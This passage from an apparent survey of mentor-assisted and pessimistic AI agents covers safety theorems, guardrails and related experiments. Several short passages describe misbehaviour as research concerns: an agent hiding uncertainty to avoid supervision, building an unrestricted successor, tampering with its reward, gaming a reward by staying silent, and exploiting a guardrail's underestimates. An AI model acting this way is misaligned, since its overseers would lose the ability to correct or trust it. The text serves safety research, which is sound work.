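C · [N⁶ · ln N · (1/ε + |A|) · (t + 1) · (1 − γ)]^(1/4),

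where C is a constant, |A| is the number of actions, and t measures how costly a mistake can be if it is not fatal. Regret here is on a scale from 0 to 1. If the agent plans 10,000 times further ahead, so that 1 − γ is 10,000 times smaller, the bound falls by a factor of 10, while the number of delegations grows only about tenfold.

The bound is much more sensitive to the number of hypotheses. Going from 10 hypotheses to 1,000 raises the bound by a factor of more than 1,000, and offsetting that increase would require a planning horizon at least a trillion times longer. Actual regret may be far below the bound, but the theorem is most informative when the designer can narrow the hypotheses to a short list.

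### When the danger is already present

The first condition is too strict if a disaster may strike at any step until someone prevents it. Every delay then lowers long-term value, so the mentor could meet the condition only by always taking the best course to prevent the disaster. The condition would therefore exclude the cases in which people most need an agent's help because they cannot prevent the disaster themselves.

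A variant of delegative reinforcement learning separates safe states, in which the danger is over, from dangerous ones. The mentor must still avoid all long-term loss in safe states. In dangerous states, the mentor may lose value at a rate of about δ per step, which is roughly the rate at which the disaster strikes, but must still sometimes take the right action. If a good policy needs τ steps on average to end the danger, the regret bound in the most relevant cases is on the order of

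δ · τ^(1/4) / (1 − γ)^(3/4).

In one example, stopping the disaster requires a code of n binary digits, and submitting a wrong code causes the disaster immediately. The mentor can recognize the right code once it is complete but otherwise enters and deletes digits at random. For n = 40, there are about a trillion codes. With δ = 1/n⁵, or about one in 100 million per step, the disaster would almost certainly happen before the mentor found the right code.

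The agent has a short list of candidate codes, so it can enter one and let the mentor decide whether to submit it. If 1 − γ shrinks like 1/n⁶, the agent's risk of disaster is at most on the order of n^(−1/4). This risk approaches zero as n grows, while the risk for the mentor alone approaches 1. The agent finds plans that the mentor could not have found, and the mentor judges whether a finished plan is safe. However, the convergence is slow, and n^(−1/4) is still about 0.4 for n = 40.

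### Safety as a product

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, do without a finite list of environments. In their model, a state is a point in a space of n measurements, such as heart rate and blood pressure, so the agent may never see exactly the same state twice. They first consider safety alone. Let μₜ(s, a) be the probability of avoiding catastrophe at step t after action a in state s, given that none has happened before. The probability of avoiding catastrophe throughout the run is the product of these values over all steps, and

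regret = ∏ μₜ(sₜ, mentor's action) − ∏ μₜ(sₜ, agent's action).

The agent never observes μ, because in practice people see whether a catastrophe occurred but not how probable it was. All its information comes from the mentor's answers.

Learning theory usually requires only that average regret per step approach zero, which is too weak to ensure safety over a whole history. Keeping the total excess risk over 10,000 steps to 1% requires an average of about 0.0001% per step. Many standard algorithms have total regret that grows like √T over T steps. Over 10,000 steps this could be 100, or an average of 1% per step, and an agent with an excess risk of 1% at every step would have a chance of about 2 × 10⁻⁴⁴ of avoiding catastrophe. This chance shrinks in longer runs even though average regret also falls. With an excess risk of 1/√T at each of T steps, it is about e^(−√T).

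Plaut, Zhu and Russell therefore require the total regret to approach zero as T grows. A longer run offers more opportunities for mistakes, but the agent knows T in advance and can be more careful at every step when T is larger.

### Similar states and similar actions

To act without asking, the agent must be able to apply an earlier answer to a new state. Plaut, Zhu and Russell assume "local generalization", which means that for some number L and all states s and s′,

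|μₜ(s, mentor's action in s) − μₜ(s, mentor's action in s′)| ≤ L × (distance between s and s′).

Suppose the dispenser uses one measurement, scaled from 0 to 1, and L = 0.1. If the nurse gave a dose at 0.50 and the reading is now 0.51, giving another dose raises the risk of catastrophe by at most 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001, or 0.1 percentage points, compared with what the nurse would do at 0.51.

The agent does not need the value of L, but the measurements must reflect what matters for safety. Plaut and colleagues give the example of spots on an X-ray, where a 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot usually carry similar risks of cancer. If the risk jumped at 3 mm, size alone would be a poor measurement, and a better one would give the two spots very different values.

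Some assumption of this kind is necessary. If any departure from the mentor's action were certain to cause a catastrophe, the agent would have to avoid every mistake. Plaut, Zhu and Russell show that an agent cannot do this with few questions, even when the mentor's policy is fairly simple.

### Why rare questions can fail

Plaut, Zhu and Russell prove that, even with local generalization, worst-case regret approaches 1 if the number of questions grows more slowly than T. In the worst case, the agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe that the mentor would certainly avoid. This holds even if the states are independent random numbers between 0 and 1 and the agent knows all of them in advance.

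The proof divides the interval from 0 to 1 into f equal sections. In each section, a coin toss decides which of two actions is safe throughout. The other action is safe at the edges of the section but causes a catastrophe with probability L/(2f) in the middle. These risks change gradually enough to satisfy local generalization, but an answer in one section gives no information about the others.

For example, let T be a million, f = 10,000 and L = 1, and let the agent ask 1,000 questions. The agent then asks nothing in at least 90% of the sections and guesses wrong in about half of these, so it takes the wrong action at about 450,000 steps. Each mistake carries an average 0.0025% risk of catastrophe, but over all of them the agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe is about 1 in 77,000.

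### When the mentor's policy is learnable

The construction works because the mentor's policy can follow any pattern of safe actions, however complicated. Plaut, Zhu and Russell next assume that the agent knows a class of policies that contains the mentor's, and that this class is learnable in one of two standard senses:

- The class has a finite Littlestone dimension. With two actions, this means that a learner who sees the correct action after each prediction can limit its total number of mistakes, even if an adversary chooses the states.
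- The class has a finite VC dimension, which is the largest number of states on which the class contains every possible pattern of actions. In addition, the states must be somewhat random, so that no small region is much more likely than under a fixed reference distribution.

Policies that give a dose whenever a reading exceeds some threshold have a VC dimension of 1. For any one reading, some thresholds lead to a dose and others to a wait, but no threshold leads to a dose at a lower reading and a wait at a higher one. The Littlestone dimension is infinite because an adversary can keep choosing readings near the threshold, where the learner doesn't know the answer. The theorem therefore covers these policies only when the readings are somewhat random.

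Under either assumption, some algorithm makes both the total regret and the rate of questions approach zero. It assigns weights to the candidate policies and asks the mentor at random steps to find out which policies agree with the mentor's choices. At each step, the weights determine a proposed action. Before taking it, the agent measures the distance to the nearest stored state in which the mentor chose the same action. If that distance is too large, it asks the mentor.

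The random questions limit the number of mistakes, and the distance check limits the cost of each one. Total excess risk is at most

(number of mistakes) × L × (largest permitted distance).

The number of mistakes can grow with T as long as the permitted distance shrinks faster. For one measurement, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors, regret falls as T^(−1/3) and the number of questions grows as T^(5/6).

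### From safety to reward

An agent can be as safe as its mentor and still be useless. Earlier guarantees for agents that ask a mentor, including the pessimistic Bayesian agent of the next section, mostly concerned safety alone. Plaut, Zhu and Russell ended by asking whether an agent could also earn high reward, in an environment with irreversible actions and no restarts, while asking its mentor less and less often. Plaut and colleagues answered yes in three steps, called reductions because each turns an algorithm for one problem into an algorithm for a harder one.

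The first reduction starts from a learner that sees the correct action after every step. The new learner asks the mentor at about k randomly chosen steps out of T and learns only from those answers. If the original learner makes at most R(k) mistakes in k steps, the new one makes at most (T/k) × R(k) mistakes in T steps.

The second adds the distance check. With the paper's settings, in a run of a million steps with one measurement and two actions, the agent asks about 31,600 random questions and the permitted distance is 0.001. For the threshold policies above, if readings are uniformly random and we ignore constant factors, the agent makes a few hundred mistakes and asks about 2,000 extra questions because of unfamiliar states. If L = 0.1, each mistake adds at most 0.01% to the risk, so together they add at most a few percent.

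The third reduction leaves the algorithm unchanged. The agent never observes μ, so its behavior cannot depend on μ, and the safety guarantee applies to every μ that satisfies local generalization. Plaut and colleagues choose μ to represent the probabilities of moving into particular sets of states. An agent with almost no regret for every such choice of μ must reach nearly the same states as the mentor, with nearly the same probabilities.

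The agent can earn less than the mentor because it reaches worse states or because it acts worse in the states it reaches. If total safety regret is at most R, the first loss is at most T × R and the second is at most R. If R falls like T^(−1/4), the total loss of reward therefore grows at most like T^(3/4), and the average loss per step approaches zero. The total loss compares separate runs by the agent and the mentor from the same starting state, so it includes everything the agent loses by entering a trap the mentor would have avoided.

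Plaut and colleagues compare the agent with the mentor rather than with the best policy, so their theorem does not guarantee that the agent will surpass the mentor, whereas Kosoy's can. However, Plaut and colleagues' theorem does not require the mentor ever to act optimally, and the agent needs no list of possible environments.

### The cost of many measurements

For n measurements, both the loss of reward and the number of questions grow like T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). The table shows what this means for questions, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors:

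| Measurements | Exponent of T | Share of steps with a question in a run of a million | Run length at which this share falls to 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3/4 | 3% | 10⁸ |
| 2 | 5/6 | 10% | 10¹² |
| 5 | 11/12 | 32% | 10²⁴ |
| 10 | 21/22 | 53% | 10⁴⁴ |

This is because the agent may need an answer near every state it could encounter, and the number of small regions needed to cover a space grows exponentially with its dimension. Plaut and colleagues note that an earlier result for infinite state spaces where every mistake is recoverable has the same exponent, so traps are not the cause. They suggest starting from recorded data so that the agent does not have to cover the whole space with questions. They also say that the algorithm is not ready for practical use, partly because it needs a long list of candidate policies that takes a lot of computation to produce.

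### Mentors who make mistakes

All these guarantees depend on how safe the mentor is. A nurse with a risk of 1 in 100,000 per step has a risk of about 9.5% over 10,000 steps, so a regret of 1% allows the agent a risk of about 10.5%. Plaut, Zhu and Russell argue that high-stakes applications should have a mentor who is almost always safe, and that it may be better to avoid an application where no such mentor exists.

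Occasional slips are a different problem, because they violate the theorems' assumptions. In the model of Plaut and colleagues, the mentor always gives the same answer in the same state. If a tired nurse gives a dose when waiting was right, the agent stores that answer and may treat later doses at similar readings as familiar. The effect on Kosoy's agent could be even worse, because a single harmful slip would make it assign probability zero to the true hypothesis, under which the mentor never takes a harmful action.

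An agent that also learns from reward can correct some of its teacher's errors. *Selective Agent Guidance via Entropy*, a 2026 study of this approach, uses a teacher model that processes images and text, can be wrong and takes a lot of compute to consult. The study aims to produce a policy that takes little compute to run and no longer needs the teacher after training. But the agent can correct the teacher by trial and error only if it can survive the mistakes it makes while learning.

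*When (and How) to Trust the Expert* (2026) tested several methods of learning from an imperfect controller on simulated control tasks, with 50 or 100 training runs for each combination of method and task. The researchers degraded the controllers by tuning them badly, biasing their actions or adding noise to their observations. Methods that started from the controller's data and took over during training collapsed when the controller was badly tuned. Another method did worse than learning without a controller when the controller performed about as well as ordinary reinforcement learning could alone. The study measured performance, not catastrophes, but it shows that access to even a competent expert can be harmful.

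A mentor who acts safely when working alone may also be unsafe after the agent has changed the situation. For example, a nurse who takes over from the agent halfway through a complicated treatment needs to know what the agent was trying to do. The agent could keep a written record of its plans for the mentor, but the mentor would still have to understand it.

### Dangers in familiar-looking states

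The distance check works only if dangerous states look unfamiliar. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that their agent must compute distances perfectly, which is like having a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations. They call building one a major open problem. They also assume that the agent observes the whole state. If a patient has an allergy that no sensor registers, the distance to an earlier patient may be zero, in which case the agent will give the dose without asking.

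Requirements on histories create the same difficulty. If the dispenser's state omits the time since the last dose, an alarm one step after a dose looks the same as an alarm ten steps after one, even though rule A forbids another dose in the first case.

Plaut's *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* reports a 2026 experiment on detecting unfamiliar situations in the video game CoinRun. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level, and the agent collected it about 95% of the time. When the researchers moved the coin elsewhere, the agent ran past it to the right-hand wall. They then let the agent hand control to a mentor for the rest of the level and compared several rules for when to do so.

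Two established methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs did no better than asking at random at the start of each level. Plaut suggests that the new position of a small yellow coin is a subtler change than those the methods are usually used to detect. Asking when the agent's most probable action had a low probability worked better. So did asking with a fixed probability at every step, because the longer the agent goes without finishing, the more likely it is to have asked. This second rule works in CoinRun because running to the wall does no harm, but it would give little protection if the wrong goal led quickly to disaster.

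*Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) studies an agent with even less information. The agent never interacts with the expert during training, but must later decide when to hand over control in a changed environment. The paper provides a benchmark with simulated experts for this problem.

An agent must also be willing to ask. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) studies this in language-model agents that write software and database queries. The researchers rewarded the agents for asking when a task lacked necessary information and for not asking otherwise. After training on 120 tasks, the agents asked more of the necessary questions and fewer unnecessary ones on new tasks. Training on either kind of work also improved the agents' questions on the other, so the ability to recognize missing information seems to carry over between at least these two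 kinds of work.

A misaligned agent might still hide its uncertainty to avoid supervision. Plaut accepts this objection and proposes training agents to be uncertain about their true objective, which would give them a reason to ask for help. The proposal is not meant to catch a misaligned agent after deployment.

### Help that arrives too late

The theorems assume that the mentor answers before the agent has to act. If the dispenser asks when an alarm sounds and the nurse takes two steps to answer, the answer comes after rule B's deadline for a dose. Plaut recommends that an agent act cautiously until help arrives, by doing nothing or following a fallback policy. This requires a fallback that stays safe until the mentor answers.

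The delay also depends on how many agents share a mentor. At the table's rate of about 3%, 30 dispensers would ask nearly one question per step on average, and a nurse who can answer only one per step would have almost no spare capacity. If the dispensers asked independently, two or more would ask in the same step about a quarter of the time. A new disease could make them all ask at once, when a delay would be most dangerous.

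Some agents ask for help after something has gone wrong. *When to Ask for Help* (Xie, Tajwar et al., 2022) considers robots that can get into states they cannot get out of without help, such as when an arm pushes an object off a table. The agent learns to detect and avoid these states, and asks for human intervention only when necessary. A person can put the object back on the table, but asking for help afterwards does not work when the harm cannot be undone, as with a fatal dose.

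If no mentor is available, the agent can only refuse to act. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) studies an agent that chooses at each step between following an existing policy and abstaining. Abstaining always earns 0, while following the policy earns at most 1 but can cause an arbitrarily large loss. The policy works well on familiar inputs, and its reward changes only gradually as inputs get farther from the familiar ones.

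If very unfamiliar inputs are common enough that the average distance is infinite, an agent that always follows the policy at the first step can have infinite expected regret. When every input's distance is as large as the number of steps T, a single trial can lose about as much reward as a good policy could earn in the whole run. This is again the problem of two actions with unknown permanent consequences, and even a cautious agent's regret must grow linearly with T.

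Between these extremes, Liaw and Plaut give an algorithm that follows the policy only within a trusted region and stops wherever the evidence shows that the policy does harm. The region grows with the length of the run. If the inputs are independent draws from one fixed distribution, average regret approaches zero, although the regret bound again grows rapidly with the number of measurements.

The guarantee requires that abstaining be safe in every state. For the dispenser, abstaining would mean waiting, which can break rule B. A hospital would have to give the dispenser another option, such as a backup device that can treat the patient until a nurse arrives.

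## Bayesian caution about events that nobody has defined

The agents in the previous section rely on a designer who can choose measurements that reflect danger or write a short list of hypotheses. Another kind of agent considers a very large set of possible environments and acts as if it were in the worst plausible one. With high probability, it never does certain things for the first time, even if nobody told it which of them would be catastrophic.

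### A pessimistic agent

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, define such an agent. It starts with a countable set of environments, each of which may depend on the whole history, and gives each environment ν a prior weight w(ν). The weights sum to 1, and the set must include the true environment μ. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the true environment's rewards never fall below some positive minimum. At each step, the agent does the following:

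1. It updates the weights by Bayes' rule. Each environment's weight is multiplied by the probability that the environment gave to the latest observation and reward, and the agent then rescales the weights so that they sum to 1.
2. It ranks the environments by weight and keeps the fewest top ones whose weights total more than β, a number below 1 that sets the degree of pessimism.
3. It finds each policy's lowest value in any of these environments and picks the policy for which this worst-case value is highest.
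4. It decides whether to let the mentor act instead. It draws one environment and one model of the mentor at random according to its current beliefs, and calculates what this mentor would earn there. If the result exceeds the agent's own worst-case value by more than a random positive margin, the mentor acts. The mentor also acts whenever the agent's worst-case value is zero.

Suppose a dispenser considers three environments and two dosing schedules, with these values:

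| Environment | Weight | Usual schedule | New schedule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 0.07 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 0.03 | 0.5 | 0 |

An agent that maximizes expected value would choose the new schedule, which averages about 0.82, compared with 0.69 for the usual one. With β = 0.95, the pessimistic agent keeps environments 1 and 2. The worst-case value across these is 0.2 for the new schedule and 0.6 for the usual one, so the agent stays with the usual schedule.

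Pessimism discourages exploration, so the agent learns about better strategies from the mentor. Cohen and Hutter prove that its policy eventually does at least as well as the mentor's and that the probability of deferring approaches zero, but they do not show how fast.

### The precedent theorem

In this section, an event is a set E of finite histories that end in an action, rather than a set of infinite histories as in the first section. The event happens when the history up to and including the latest action belongs to E. One example is "the dispenser has just given a third dose in a row". Another is "the latest action will probably cause a collapse within a day", provided that a program can work this out from the history.

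The theorem requires the agent's set to contain every environment that a program can simulate within certain limits on time and memory. It covers only events that a program can recognize within slightly tighter limits. For example, if the set contains all environments that a program can simulate in polynomial time, the theorem covers all events that a program can recognize in polynomial time.

For each such event there is a constant c_E > 0 such that

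P(the agent never causes E for the first time) ≥ 1 − (1 − β)/(c_E · w(μ)).

The designer does not have to describe the event, or even think of it. The agent avoids it because it has never happened before.

The proof uses an imaginary environment μ_E, which behaves exactly like the true one until E happens and then gives zero reward forever. In the section on learning by trial, an imaginary environment that rewards the next attempt forever forces some agents to try everything. Here an imaginary environment does the opposite:

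1. The agent's set contains μ_E, because a program can simulate the true environment and check for E at every step. Let c_E be the ratio of the two prior weights, w(μ_E)/w(μ).
2. Until E happens, both environments give the same probability to everything the agent observes. The ratio of their weights therefore stays at c_E.
3. The true environment is unlikely to lose much of its weight. The reciprocal of its weight does not rise on average, so the chance that it ever grows by a factor of k is at most 1/k. Otherwise, someone could profit on average by buying a share at this price and selling it after such a rise.
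4. The environments that the agent disregards have a total weight below 1 − β. If the weight of μ_E is greater than that, the agent must take μ_E into account.
5. Any policy whose next action causes E then has a worst-case value of zero. If another policy has a positive worst-case value, the agent chooses that one. If none does, the mentor acts.

The argument can fail only if the true environment's weight falls from w(μ) to (1 − β)/c_E or less. By step 3, this happens with probability at most (1 − β)/(c_E · w(μ)).

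### The price of a small failure probability

The product c_E · w(μ) is the prior weight of μ_E. If it is 0.001, bounding the failure probability at 1% requires β = 0.99999. With β = 0.999, the bound is 100%, so the theorem provides no guarantee.

Realistic weights may be much smaller. Suppose the prior halves an environment's weight for every extra bit in its program, and that recognizing the event takes 20 extra bits. Then c_E is about one in a million. If w(μ) = 0.001, a failure probability of 1% requires 1 − β to be about 10⁻¹¹. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act for a while at the start, so that w(μ) grows before the agent takes over. But this does not change c_E, because μ and μ_E fit the observations equally well. Even if w(μ) rose to 0.5, 1 − β would have to be about 5 × 10⁻⁹.

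A single value of β covers many events. The proof depends on the true environment keeping enough weight, and weight that is enough for one event is also enough for every event with the same or a larger c_E. The failure probability therefore does not add up over these events.

Such a high β also makes the agent cautious about harmless novelties. The millionth step of a run, for example, is an unprecedented event that a short program can detect. If the agent still considers an environment in which all reward stops at that step, every action has a worst-case value of zero and the mentor has to act. The next positive reward rules out that environment, and the agent can continue.

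### What the guarantee leaves out

The theorem covers only the first occurrence of E. A positive reward after E rules out μ_E. If a nurse gives three doses in a row in an emergency, this sets a precedent for doing so at other times. "Three doses in a row without an alarm" would still be unprecedented, but recognizing it may take a longer program, which would mean a smaller c_E.

The mentor may also cause the event. Cohen and Hutter observe that people might trust a mentor not to stumble into a complicated failure even if the mentor couldn't recognize it. That trust does not help if the environment completes the event. Suppose E contains every history with a collapse in it. After the sensor reports a collapse, any action completes the event, so the agent can satisfy the theorem by letting the nurse choose the next action. The theorem can help prevent collapses only if the event describes the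 actions that lead to them.

The theorem doesn't cover events that are too hard to recognize, or harms that depend on something the history doesn't reveal. The agent is also practical only for very simple sets of environments. If the set included all polynomial-time environments, no computer could update the weights and search for the best worst-case policy.

Cohen and Hutter also show that the agent does not become a copy of the mentor as β approaches 1. In their example, the mentor chooses heads or tails by tossing a fair coin. Heads earns a reward of 1 and tails earns 1/2, so the mentor averages 3/4. The agent's long-run share of heads stays above one half, no matter how pessimistic the agent is.

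Let E be the event that an observer becomes 99% certain that the choices are biased toward heads. E would have only a small probability if the mentor made every choice, but with the agent it is certain to happen eventually. This does not contradict the precedent theorem, because when β is close enough to 1, the mentor probably makes the choice that convinces the observer. By then the agent has chosen heads so often that one more fair toss is enough. The bias is an improvement in this example, but in general an agent can create a situation in which its mentor's ordinary behavior completes an event the mentor alone would almost never have caused.

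### Golden handcuffs

Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, replace the worst case with an average over all computable environments. True rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's prior allows for rewards as low as −L, for a large L. After a long period of good rewards, the agent has little to gain and much to lose by trying something new. If its expected value falls to −1 or below, a mentor takes over. Mentors also take over at random times, less and less often, so the agent can learn from them.

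Let K(E) be the length in bits of the shortest program that recognizes E. For some constant C, if

L ≥ 2^(K(E) + C),

the agent never causes E until a mentor has done so. This guarantee has no failure probability, and its safety condition, unlike Cohen and Hutter's bound, does not depend on the true environment's prior weight. But each extra bit in the event's description doubles the L required.

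It also gives some protection after the first occurrence. The agent can cause the nth occurrence only if

n · (log₂(n + 1))² > L / 2^(K(E) + C).

If L is 1,000 times the minimum, the event must have happened at least 36 times before the agent can cause it, so a nurse's single emergency would no longer be enough of a precedent.

A larger L means more interruptions. In expectation, the agent defers because of low expected value on at most L · ln(1/w(μ))/(1 − γ) steps. For L = 1,000, γ = 0.99 and w(μ) = 0.001, this is about 690,000 steps. The number is still finite, and Ebtekar and Cohen also prove a regret bound relative to the best mentor, which the 2020 agent lacked.

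The agent is still not computable. It cannot tell good novelties from bad ones, so it may be unable to achieve results that no mentor can. Ebtekar and Cohen also warn that it might create a successor without the handcuffs, which a mentor might be unable to stop.

### Imitating a demonstrator

An agent that only imitates a person, with no reward to maximize, should behave more like that person. But one mistake can lead it into situations the person would never have encountered. Earlier theory dealt with this by assuming that the environment restarts. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) drops that assumption and bounds the probability of an event under the imitator in terms of its probability under the demonstrator.

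The imitator assigns weights to a countable set of policies that the demonstrator might be following. It considers a policy if its weight is at least α times the total weight of all policies that are at least as likely. It takes each action with the lowest probability that any of these considered policies assigns to it. These probabilities can total less than 1, and with the remaining probability the imitator asks the demonstrator to act.

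Suppose the imitator takes two policies seriously, one that gives a dose with probability 0.9 and another that gives it with probability 0.6. The imitator then gives a dose with probability 0.6, waits with probability 0.1, and asks with probability 0.3. As it learns, the policies it takes seriously come to agree, and it asks less often.

With probability at least 1 − α/w, where w is the prior weight of the demonstrator's true policy, the imitator always keeps that policy among those it considers. As long as it does, it never chooses an action itself with a higher probability than the demonstrator would, so it never does anything the demonstrator would never do.

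For events that are merely unlikely, the guarantee is weaker. Let p be the probability that the demonstrator would cause some event within t steps. For very small p, the probability that the imitator causes it, while taking the true policy seriously throughout, is at most about

t² · s / (ln(1/p))³, where s = |A| · (24/w + 12)/α³

and |A| is the number of actions. This approaches zero as p does, but extremely slowly. With two actions, w = 0.01, α = 0.0001 and 1,000 steps, the bound falls below 100% only if p is less than about 1 in 10^7,000,000.

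A simpler calculation gives a better bound for short runs. If the imitator asks with probability θ, the total probability of any action, whoever chooses it, is at most 1 + θ times what it would be under the demonstrator. In the example above, if the true probability of a dose is 0.6, the total is 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.78, or 1.3 times as much. Since θ is at most 1, the factor over ten steps is at most 2¹⁰ = 1,024, so an event with a probability of one in a billion under the demonstrator has a probability of at most about one in a million. This factor can grow exponentially with the length of the run, so the theorem eventually gives the better bound.

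Cohen, Hutter and Nanda tested the imitator on a simulated travel agent who recommends restaurants to three clients. Each client wants a particular random mix of restaurants and quits if the recommendations so far are strong evidence of a different mix, much like the observer of the coin tosses. The imitator considered about half a million possible policies. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, it asked for help an average of 487 times per run, or for about 4% of the recommendations. No client quit in any of the runs.

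The theory assumes that the imitator's set of policies contains the demonstrator's exact policy, which is unrealistic when the demonstrator is a person. The designer also has to choose α well below w without knowing w. The imitator is not designed to outperform the demonstrator.

### Why staying close to an imitator can fail

Developers of language models try to combine imitation with improvement. They first train a base model to predict human text, then use reinforcement learning to increase its reward while penalizing it for moving too far from the base model. They usually measure the distance by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of

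log(probability under the new policy / probability under the base model)

over what the new policy does. This works well if the base model is itself safe, because making a rare action common is costly and taking an action that the base model rules out has an infinite cost.

*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows that constraining a new policy to stay close to a base model can fail when the base model is a learned imitation of a safe person. Suppose the person never presses a certain button, but the imitator presses it with a probability of one in a million because its training data do not rule out that the person would. A new policy that copies the imitator is at zero distance from it but at infinite distance from the person.

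Unprecedented events make the problem much worse. For every policy the demonstrator might be following, there is another that behaves identically until some event E and then maximizes reward by any means. If the second policy's program is Δ bits longer, the imitator's prior gives it at least 2^(−Δ) times the weight of the first. No data can change this ratio before E. After E, the new policy can therefore start maximizing reward with a total penalty of at most about Δ bits, however long it continues. Δ is small when both the event and the measure of reward are simple.

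The precedent theorem uses the same reasoning, with the opposite effect. An open-minded learner can't rule out that everything changes after E. The pessimistic agent avoids causing E because disaster might follow. The KL-constrained agent can behave recklessly after E because it can't rule out that a person would do the same.

More training data hardly helps. As the data grow, the complexity of the simplest event that has not yet happened increases more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. Limiting the total variation distance instead would be worse. Under that limit, only the actions that maximize reward become more likely, even with a perfect copy of the person as the base model.

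An experiment with the language model Mixtral showed part of this effect. The model played a teacher in a conversation and received reward when the simulated student's replies had a positive tone. Its KL budget for the whole conversation was 10 or 20 nats, where 10 nats corresponds to a probability ratio of about 22,000. An empty reply from the student counted as neutral, for a reward of 0.5, so the teacher learned to say nothing. It used most of its KL budget early in the conversation to establish this pattern, and continuing the pattern then added almost no KL divergence.

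Another language model preferred the original teacher's conversations to those of the 20-nat version in 89% of comparisons. The researchers doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations would contain a teacher who stays silent like this, so the new policy was probably much further from human behavior than from the base model. Silence is a mild failure. The experiment also did not test the theory's further assumption that the best strategies for obtaining reward are generally simple.

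One proposed remedy is to use the cautious imitator of 2021 as the base policy. As long as the demonstrator's true policy is among those the imitator treats as plausible, the imitator gives each action a probability no higher than the demonstrator's. A new policy's distance from the imitator is then at least as large as its distance from the demonstrator, so a limit on the first also limits the second. The agent must sometimes ask for help instead of acting, and nobody yet knows how to approximate this imitator with a large neural network.

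### Bounding the probability of harm

A designer can also apply this caution to the agent's proposed actions, whatever method the agent uses to choose them. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) compares the problem to a committee whose members hold different theories about the world, one of which is true. If nobody knows which, the highest estimate of harm that any member gives is a safe upper bound. In practice some theories are less plausible than others, so the bound uses only the credible ones.

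Let each theory i predict both the observations and the probability of harm. A theory is credible if its weight, given the history so far, is at least α times the total weight of all theories that are at least as likely. If α is less than δ times the true theory's prior weight, then with probability at least 1 − δ, at every step and for every proposed action,

P(harm | history, action, true theory) ≤ max over credible i of P(harm | history, action, theory i).

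The proof again relies on the true theory being unlikely to lose much weight. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory stays credible throughout, so the highest estimate among the credible theories is never below the true value. The observations don't have to be independent, and no state has to recur.

Suppose three theories have weights of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01, and put the chance that a proposed dose causes harm at 0.1%, 2% and 40% respectively. The weighted average is about 0.7%. With α = 0.05, the first two theories are credible and the bound is 2%. With α = 0.005, all three are credible and the bound is 40%. A guardrail with a 1% limit would allow the dose if it used the average, but reject it if it used either bound.

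If the observations are independent draws from a fixed distribution, the true theory eventually outweighs the others. A guardrail can then use the single theory with the highest product of weight and predicted probability of harm. After enough data, this theory's estimate is at least as high as the true probability of harm, but the theorem does not establish how much data is enough.

Both bounds apply to one action at a time, so the risks that a guardrail allows can still add up over a run.

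The credible set can also help against tampering. Suppose one theory predicts when harm occurs and another predicts when an instrument records harm. While the instrument works, the data cannot distinguish the two theories, so both stay credible if α is small enough. If tampering with the instrument is harmful under the theory about actual harm, the guardrail can block the first attempt. After a successful attempt, however, the data would favor the theory about recorded harm. Cohen and Hutter argue informally that a pessimistic agent would avoid taking control of its reward for a similar reason. The agent would consider both the hypothesis that reward depends on the number someone types and the hypothesis that it depends on whether the operators are satisfied. Tampering would earn little reward under the second hypothesis.

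### The exploding bandit

The 2024 experiment used a simulated slot machine with ten arms. Each arm has ten known features that are on or off, and its average reward is the number of "on" features that also appear in a hidden pattern. Each of the 1,024 possible patterns corresponds to one theory. If a single reward exceeds a threshold, the machine explodes and the episode ends, so the arms with the highest rewards are also the most dangerous. An episode lasts at most 25 steps.

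The researchers compared several guardrails over 10,000 episodes. A guardrail given the true pattern prevented nearly all explosions when its limit on the risk per action was low enough. With a limit of 10%, it allowed many, since 25 actions that each carry a 10% risk have a 93% chance of causing at least one explosion.

The guardrail based on credible theories depended strongly on α. With α close to zero, it rejected almost every action, so there were few explosions and little reward. With α close to 1, it rarely rejected anything and explosions were frequent. At intermediate values, it performed about as well as a guardrail that used the weighted average. Each pattern has a prior weight of 1/1,024, so the theorem's guarantee holds only if α is below that. The experiment therefore supports the theory but also shows that a strict guarantee can greatly reduce reward.

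Bengio, Cohen and colleagues list this overcaution as an open problem, along with the difficulty of calculating the weights and finding in time the credible theory that assigns the highest probability to harm. If a neural network estimates the bound, an agent might learn to find actions whose danger the network underestimates.

### Guardrails in 2025 and 2026

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes a system called Scientist AI for this role. It would explain and predict the world without pursuing goals of its own, and would block another system's action if the estimated probability of harm was too high. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) objects that a filter weaker than the system it guards cannot reliably block all harmful prompts, and that if the filter is equally capable, it is unclear why anyone would use the untrusted system.

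In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) address whether training could produce a predictor that systematically hides danger, a question the 2024 bound leaves open. Their predictor learns to approximate the Bayesian probability of statements given a fixed set of data. They separate facts from claims in the data, usually recording a text that asserts X as "this source asserted X". Training never rewards the predictor for what happens after someone uses its predictions. In use, a guardrail withholds an answer if the predicted odds of a specified harm are too much higher with the answer than without it.

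Their theorem concerns harms that require many coordinated errors or very large ones. It states that

P(training produces a dangerous predictor) ≤ C · R.

Randomly initialized predictors can be grouped by their error on the training objective. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group, and C limits the factor by which training can increase that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues give reasons to expect both numbers to be small but do not measure them for a real system.

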